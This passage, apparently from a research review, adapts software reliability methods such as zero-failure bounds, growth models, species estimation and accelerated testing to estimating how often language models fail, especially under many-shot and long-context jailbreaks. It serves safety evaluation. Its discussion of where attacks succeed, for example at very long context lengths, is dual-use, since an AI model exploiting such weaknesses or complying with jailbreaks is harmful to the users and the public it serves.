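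Outsiders who can see only a commercial model's text output are limited to direct sampling and the less efficient form of the tail fit. Developers can use all five methods on their own models. The tail fit forecasts the worst of many queries, while the other methods estimate how often a model fails on queries already chosen.

Every method still relies on a judge. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will raise about 100 false alarms for each real failure. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events that a computer can check exactly, and Reichherzer and colleagues used code checks and executable tests, but there is no such test for harmful advice.

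### Estimating rare failures in long contexts

None of these studies varied input length. Yang and colleagues varied output length, from 10 to 50 tokens. In importance sampling, each extra output token multiplies the weight by another ratio, but extra input tokens add no ratios. In principle, the method could therefore work as well after 100,000 tokens of context as after 100, if the altered model still fails in the same ways as the original.

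An experiment could place the same 50 requests after contexts of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens and estimate each request's failure probability at each length. With 1,000 samples per estimate, this would take 250,000 answers. If the failure rate were one in a million, direct sampling would take 2.5 billion answers to see ten failures per estimate. The model can process each context once and reuse the result for all 1,000 answers, which saves most of the computation for long inputs.

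Such an experiment would fill a gap in the many-shot results. When an attack almost never works, neither observed success rates nor the NLLs of long answers show how likely a model is to comply. Importance sampling estimates the probability of any harmful answer, so it could show whether a rise in that probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 at short context lengths predicts the success rate at longer ones.

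Researchers would need to check the altered model at every context length, because a steering vector made from short prompts may miss failures that occur only in long ones, such as a model losing track of its instructions. They could compare the estimates with direct counts wherever failures are common enough to count. ALE would need the same checks, because the slope could change with context length.

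A random test may include too few long inputs for the tail fit to account for them. If one conversation in 2,000 exceeds 100,000 tokens, a random test of 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing none, while a million conversations in real use would include about 500. Testing a fixed number of conversations in each length range and fitting each range separately would avoid this problem.

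Rare failures are harder to estimate in long conversations and agent runs because the model's own output is long. Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the weights over all turns and uses a simulated user, but they did not test it. If each turn reduced the effective number of samples by 20%, only about 0.001% would remain after 50 turns. Splitting might suit agents better because their steps provide natural checkpoints, and events such as gaining access to a restricted file may show progress towards a failure more clearly than the first words of a story do. Researchers would have to copy the agent's whole working environment at each checkpoint, which is feasible in a simulation but rarely on live systems.

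## Reliability models from software engineering

Software engineers have estimated failure rates from limited testing since the 1970s. Some models predict how quickly failures become rarer as testers fix faults. Other methods show what testers can claim after a test with no failures, or estimate how much of a program's behaviour is still unseen. None was designed for a failure rate that changes with input length, and several of their assumptions don't hold for language models.

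### Finding and fixing faults

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that occurs when an input triggers it. In a reliability growth model, testers run the program, fix the fault behind each failure and keep testing. Failures become rarer as they remove faults, and the model extrapolates this trend.

The Jelinski–Moranda model, one of the earliest, assumes that the program starts with K faults and that each adds the same amount, Φ, to the failure rate. While testers wait for the i-th failure, i − 1 faults are already gone, so the rate is

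Φ·(K − (i − 1)).

With 12 faults and Φ = 0.02 per hour, the first failure takes about four hours on average. After ten repairs, two faults remain and the next failure takes about 25 hours.

*Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) lists the model's other assumptions: failures are independent and equally severe, testing resembles real use, and every repair is immediate and introduces no new faults. A later variant by Goel and Okumoto allows for failed repairs.

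Goel and Okumoto's best-known model, from 1979, predicts the expected number of failures by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the number of failures that testing would eventually reveal and b is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. The failure rate is ab·e^(−bt), so it falls exponentially. The Crow–AMSAA model, which came from military engineering, uses a power law instead:

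N(t) = λt^β.

Its failure rate is λβ·t^(β−1), which falls over time if β is below 1. The expected number of failures has no upper limit.

The assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure is often badly wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. When faults differ this much, testers find the ones that cause failures most often first, so the failure rate falls quickly and then slowly. The power law in repeated jailbreak attempts arises in a similar way, because the easiest requests succeed first.

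### One failure record, two forecasts

Suppose a program fails ten times in 100 hours of testing, after 2, 5, 9, 14, 21, 29, 40, 54, 71 and 93 hours, and testers fix a fault each time. For the Crow–AMSAA model, the maximum-likelihood estimate, which makes the observed record as probable as possible, is

β = 10 / Σ ln(100/tᵢ) = 10/16.03 ≈ 0.62,

where tᵢ is the time of the i-th failure. Setting N(100) to 10 then gives λ ≈ 0.57. For the Goel–Okumoto model, b is the solution of

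1/b − 100/(e^(100b) − 1) = 33.8,

where 33.8 is the average failure time. This gives b ≈ 0.021 and a ≈ 11.4, so the model expects only 1.4 more failures, however long testing continues.

| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Goel–Okumoto | Crow–AMSAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 7 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 75 | 9 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 200 | not yet tested | 11.2 | 15.4 |
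| 1,000 | not yet tested | 11.4 | 42 |

Both curves are within one failure of the recorded count at each of these times, so ten failures are too few to choose between them. But one model predicts one or two more failures over the next 900 hours, and the other predicts 32. Another 100 hours of testing would probably show which is closer, since the models predict 1.2 and 5.4 failures, respectively, for that period.

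Even if the power law is correct, small changes in its exponent can change its predictions by orders of magnitude. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2024) used a modified Crow–AMSAA formula to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive in testing to reach a target fatality rate. When the failure rate fell as the 0.5 power of distance, the estimate was four trillion miles. With an exponent of 0.3, it was about 10²¹ miles. Perrone founded a company in the industry and chose these exponents for illustration, so neither distance is a serious forecast. In many-shot jailbreaking, the number of shots an attacker needs is sensitive to the exponent in the same way, because it depends on 1/α.

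### An audit of fitted curves

*An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, November 2026) examines what users of such models can justifiably conclude. It separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that the model is mathematically valid (its failure rate is never negative, for example), that the fitted curve has a certain shape, and that the real failure process has that shape. The audit covers three families of growth model and concentrates on inflection points, where the failure rate stops rising and starts to fall, or the reverse.

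A computer can check the first two claims well. The main test used 180 artificial cases, 174 of which were mathematically valid. Huynh's program certified the shape of the curve in 169 of the valid cases and reached no verdict on the other five. All 169 results matched an independent calculation. In a separate test, the audit rejected all 840 records that contained a mathematical error, while four simpler checks together rejected 646.

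The third claim is much harder to establish. Huynh simulated 1,000 failure histories from known curves and fitted models to the histories. In about a third of them, the fitted curve had a different number of inflection points from the true one. Huynh also tested a statistical procedure that lists every number of inflection points compatible with the data. For 200 histories whose true inflection point was near the end of testing, the procedure narrowed the list to one number only 22 times, and 11 of those numbers were wrong. This is evidence against one procedure, and others may do better.

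A real example is an IBM program with 46 recorded failures over 21 days. Huynh fitted a curve to the first 14 days, in which the failure rate rose throughout. When the curve is extended to day 21, the failure rate peaks at about day 14.6, just after the data used in the fit, so the apparent improvement is entirely an extrapolation. The curve predicted 19.1 failures in the last seven days and 16 occurred, a difference well within the range of chance. However, a good forecast of the total is only weak evidence that the rate peaked near day 14.6.

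Forecasts also depended on whether two parameters were required to be equal, as they are in the original form of one model. Across three published failure records, this requirement changed the forecast by more than 5% in 17 of 18 comparisons, but it changed the number of inflection points in only six. Two curves with the same general shape can therefore give noticeably different forecasts.

### When testing finds no failures

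If a program has a failure probability p on each run and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After 50 clean runs, the bound is 5.8%. The Wilson interval given earlier for the same result went up to 7.1%, partly because it is two-sided. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If developers then changed the program to fix the fault, strictly speaking, they would need a new series of tests, because the old runs tested a different program.

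A bound of 0.1% is weak for a service with billions of users. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, as mentioned earlier, so this bound would allow 2.5 million failures a day. To claim a rate below one in a million, a tester needs three million runs without a failure. If each run has a 100,000-token context, that is 300 billion tokens of input.

The bound also applies only to the operational profile (the distribution of inputs in real use) that the tests represent. If a model failed in every conversation longer than 100,000 tokens but never in shorter ones, and one conversation in 2,000 was that long, its overall failure rate would be 0.05%, well below the bound. But it would fail every time for someone who used it only for documents longer than 100,000 tokens.

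Testers can avoid this by making a separate claim for each range of lengths. Xingyu Zhao gives the hypothetical requirement that testers of a customer-support model be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations. They would need at least 119 independent conversations without a serious failure to meet it. To meet it separately in each of five ranges of length, they would need 595, even if most real conversations fall in the shortest range.

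The limits of testing are most severe for safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for such software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can demonstrate. In a 2011 retrospective, they recalled that the discussion began with requirements for fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. By the formula above, demonstrating this rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one copy of the software or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

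A Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean record promises about a longer future. If testers begin by considering all failure probabilities equally likely, the chance that a program with n clean runs will complete m more is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean runs, a program has about a 50% chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure, but only a 9% chance of completing another 30,000. Stronger claims require other evidence, such as knowledge of how the program works.

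However, such knowledge is hard to turn into a number. Suppose a model complies with 1% of attacks and a separate filter misses 1% of harmful answers. If their errors are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If both fail on the same 1% of attacks, one in 100 does. Confirming the lower rate by testing the complete system takes about 30,000 runs without a successful attack, the same number needed without knowing that the system has two parts. Independence is especially doubtful in long contexts, where the same filler can weaken the model's refusals and hide the harmful text from the filter.

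Some researchers are less pessimistic. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest", which leaves room for useful claims at those levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Language models are well suited to modest claims because developers can run thousands of tests in parallel.

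### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A test with no failures may also have missed whole kinds of behaviour. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates how much was missed, using methods that ecologists use to count species. The tests come from a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. Each path an input takes through the program counts as a species, and a path only one input has taken is a singleton.

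The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new path is

number of singletons / number of inputs.

A large number of singletons, paths that only one input has taken, suggests that many other rare paths remain undiscovered. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 447 singletons, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million and the program had not crashed.

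Böhme treats this estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new kind of crash, since any such crash would be a new species. The limit is loose, because if the inputs were independent, 124.8 million of them without a crash would bound the crash rate at 0.024 in a million, about 30 times lower. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much behaviour of any kind remains unseen.

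Estimates of the total number of paths were less stable. Böhme used the formula

total ≈ paths found + (singletons)² / (2 × paths taken exactly twice).

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

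Böhme also forecast how much of the program's code the fuzzer would reach. Eight of 11 forecasts were within one percentage point of the measured figure. But a forecast made at ten minutes predicted 71.7% coverage five minutes later, and the measured figure was 83.3%. Coverage jumped because the fuzzer, AFL, concentrates on inputs that have reached new code. Ecologists usually advise extrapolating to at most twice the sample size, though some of Böhme's longer forecasts were accurate.

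The same method could help with jailbreaks. If 10,000 attempts produce 40 kinds of failure and 12 of them occur only once, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new kind is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This estimate applies only to further attempts of the same sort. Tests with short prompts can't measure failures that occur only in long contexts, so testers would need to count the kinds seen only once separately at each length. They would also have to agree on what counts as a different kind of failure, which is much easier for paths through a program than for harmful answers.

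### Length as a stress

No published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to attack success rates against context length. There is good reason not to fit one directly, because these models assume that failures become rarer over time as people repair the program. Adding text to a prompt repairs nothing and often makes failures more common. Crow–AMSAA and the many-shot law are both power laws, but Crow–AMSAA uses testing time as its variable, while the many-shot law uses the number of examples in the prompt.

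A better analogy is accelerated life testing, in which engineers expose a component to harsher conditions than it will meet in use. For many components, average lifetime follows

L = A·V^(−k),

where V is a stress such as voltage, and A and k are fitted constants. If k is 5, doubling the voltage cuts the lifetime by a factor of 32, so a component that lasts 1,000 hours at double voltage should last about 32,000 at the normal one. Engineers measure lifetimes at several high stresses and extrapolate down to normal use.

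Engineers extrapolate from harsh conditions to mild ones, while most forecasts about context length go the other way. The engineers' approach could be useful for estimating rare failures in short prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds 6.4% of the time at 64,000 tokens and 1.6% at 16,000, in proportion to length. Extending that line down to 1,000 tokens gives 0.1%. Testers could check this estimate with several thousand short prompts, which take little compute to run.

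Accelerated testing works only if the same mechanism causes failures at every stress level. Heat can make a component age faster, but enough heat melts it, and the time it takes to melt is a poor guide to normal ageing. Context length seems to pose a similar problem. The success rate of Kim and colleagues' attack on Llama 3.1 70B rebounded only near the maximum length, so an accelerated test there would have greatly overestimated the danger at 32,000 tokens.

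*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes three ways to accelerate testing of an AI system: run it more often, give it harder inputs, such as adversarial ones, or put it in a harsher environment, such as one where its tools fail. Repeated jailbreak attempts are closest to the first, and long filler text is closer to the second. A long agent task combines more use with harder input, and its hazards may also change as it proceeds, so a single stress variable is unlikely to describe it well.

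Pan and colleagues also cite a survival analysis of adversarial conversations that is closer to this approach. It used accelerated failure time models, in which each condition lengthens or shortens the time until failure. Abrupt changes of meaning during the conversation sharply raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer, and the survival models could be used to warn of the first inconsistent answer before it occurred. The study measured time in turns and treated what happened in those turns as the stress, which separates exposure from difficulty.

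### Repairs to a model

Reliability growth models fit more naturally when the horizontal axis is successive versions of a language model. Pan and colleagues count retraining, policy changes and tighter permissions as repairs. A developer could measure the success rate of the same attacks after each repair and fit a growth curve to the results.

The assumption that repairs introduce no new faults is doubtful for language models. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, was weaker against single persuasion attempts than the earlier Fable 5. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Yim studied seven years of outages at machine-learning services with billions of users and found that one-parameter curves did not fit. Developers were constantly adding faults as well as removing them, so there was no fixed number of faults to remove.

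As an example, Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads. They modelled the number per mile as changing by a constant percentage each month. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the events varied about twice as much as independent events should. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI still fell clearly, while Zoox's stayed flat.

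Language-model developers would need the same information about exposure, such as the number of conversations at each length. A fall in reported jailbreaks could otherwise mean only that fewer people were trying. A combined model might use

failure rate = c·e^(−bv)·(L/1,000)^k,

where v is the number of repairs, L is the context length in tokens, and b, c and k are fitted constants. This would assume that a repair reduces failures by the same proportion at every length. Training on short attacks may well do less for long ones, in which case k would have to change with v.

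### Failures that come in runs

The bound of 3/n assumes that test results are independent, but replies within one conversation usually aren't. Suppose 3,000 clean replies come from 60 conversations of 50 replies each. If a conversation tends to be either entirely safe or mostly unsafe, the test is closer to 60 independent observations than to 3,000. The 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe conversations is then about 4.9%.

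In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (July 2026), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions, with all the reasoning tasks in one continuous conversation and all the coding tasks in another. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the conversation is in one of several unobserved states, each with its own success rate. For Claude's reasoning tasks, the fitted model had three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The conversation stayed in the same state from one task to the next 94% to 98% of the time.

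They conclude that assuming independence can make reliability estimates overconfident. This is true in principle, but their simulation does not show it directly. When the simulated results were dependent, the hidden Markov model predicted held-out results better than the standard method, and its estimate was off by 0.0006 instead of 0.0075. Its interval was also much wider, at 0.162 compared with 0.024. But an error of 0.0075 would normally fall within the narrower interval, so these figures are not evidence that the standard method was overconfident.

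The evidence for dependence in the real conversations is weak. On tasks held out from the fit, the three-state model gave Claude's actual results only about 1.2 times the probability that a one-state model did. Shuffling the results, which should have removed any dependence between neighbouring tasks, made the interval slightly wider instead of narrower. In the simulation with independent results, the hidden Markov model's interval was also 0.146 wide, compared with 0.026 for the standard method. Much of the extra width may therefore come from the model's additional parameters.

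The experiment also can't show whether a longer context caused failures, because the researchers didn't repeat any group of tasks in fresh conversations. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn against reading it as direct evidence about the build-up of context in real use. Their model assumes that the chance of moving between states stays the same throughout a conversation, so it can represent failures that come in runs, but not a language model that becomes steadily more likely to enter a bad state as the context grows.

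Testers who don't want to model the dependence can treat each whole conversation as one test, but this makes the sample much smaller. Some conservative Bayesian bounds also remain valid when tests are dependent.

### Different users, different rates

The second assumption, a fixed operational profile, fails whenever people start using a model differently. An earlier method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, for a stated mix of tasks (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*). According to Xingyu Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two of the reading tests in the HIP-LLM evaluation. A user with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would see an average success rate of 87%, and a user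 with the opposite mix would see 59%. If tasks are independent, the first user has a 26% chance of ten successes in a row, and the second has a 0.5% chance.

HIP-LLM also allows for disagreement about what to believe before testing. It uses imprecise probability, which gives the range of estimates from a set of reasonable starting beliefs instead of relying on one belief. For example, after 50 tests without a failure, someone who began with all failure rates equally likely would expect a rate of 1.9%, while someone who began by expecting one failure in 1,000 would expect about 0.1%. With few tests, the range can be wide enough to show that the data do little to narrow down the failure rate.

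The method assumes that every task starts in a new conversation. Its developers say that long contexts and agents that carry information between tasks violate this assumption and need a fundamentally different approach. The hidden Markov model was a first attempt at such an approach.

Even a precise profile of tasks can miss differences that affect failure. Xingyu Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the format of a prompt moved Llama 2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Context length could matter in the same way. If two users asked the same question, one in a new chat and one after 80,000 tokens of earlier work, a profile that records only the subject would not distinguish the two requests.

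Zhao proposes stating each reliability claim for a particular group of users, version of the service and period, and testing again when any of these changes. Testers can also use the old results to recalculate the average for a new mix of lengths, provided that they tested every length enough times. Zhao offers this as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated the whole process on a real service.

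### Attackers who adapt

An attacker is harder to account for than an ordinary user because an attacker may have no stable profile. Someone who learns that a model is weak at 100,000 tokens can send every request at that length. A failure that occurs in 0.05% of ordinary conversations could then occur in nearly all of the attacker's. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate question from reliability and says that a reliability claim can't replace a security argument.

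Testers can still bound the success rate of a single attack procedure. They fix the procedure in advance, including how it responds to refusals, and treat each complete run against a randomly chosen request as one test. If 3,000 independent runs all fail, they can be 95% confident that the procedure succeeds less than about 0.1% of the time on requests chosen the same way. This bound holds even if the procedure adapts within a run, but it does not cover a different procedure, a longer prompt, or an attacker who studies the results and designs a new attack.

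Deliberately difficult tests also serve a different purpose from reliability tests. Zhao compares the first kind to a driving lesson, where the instructor repeats the manoeuvres the learner finds hardest, and the second to a driving test, which is meant to resemble ordinary driving. Most jailbreak benchmarks are closer to the lesson. They are good at finding weaknesses, but their success rates don't estimate how often a model fails in normal use. Testers could use importance sampling to estimate that rate from benchmark results if they knew how much more often each hard case appears in the test than in real use, but nobody knows that ratio for an attacker's future choices.
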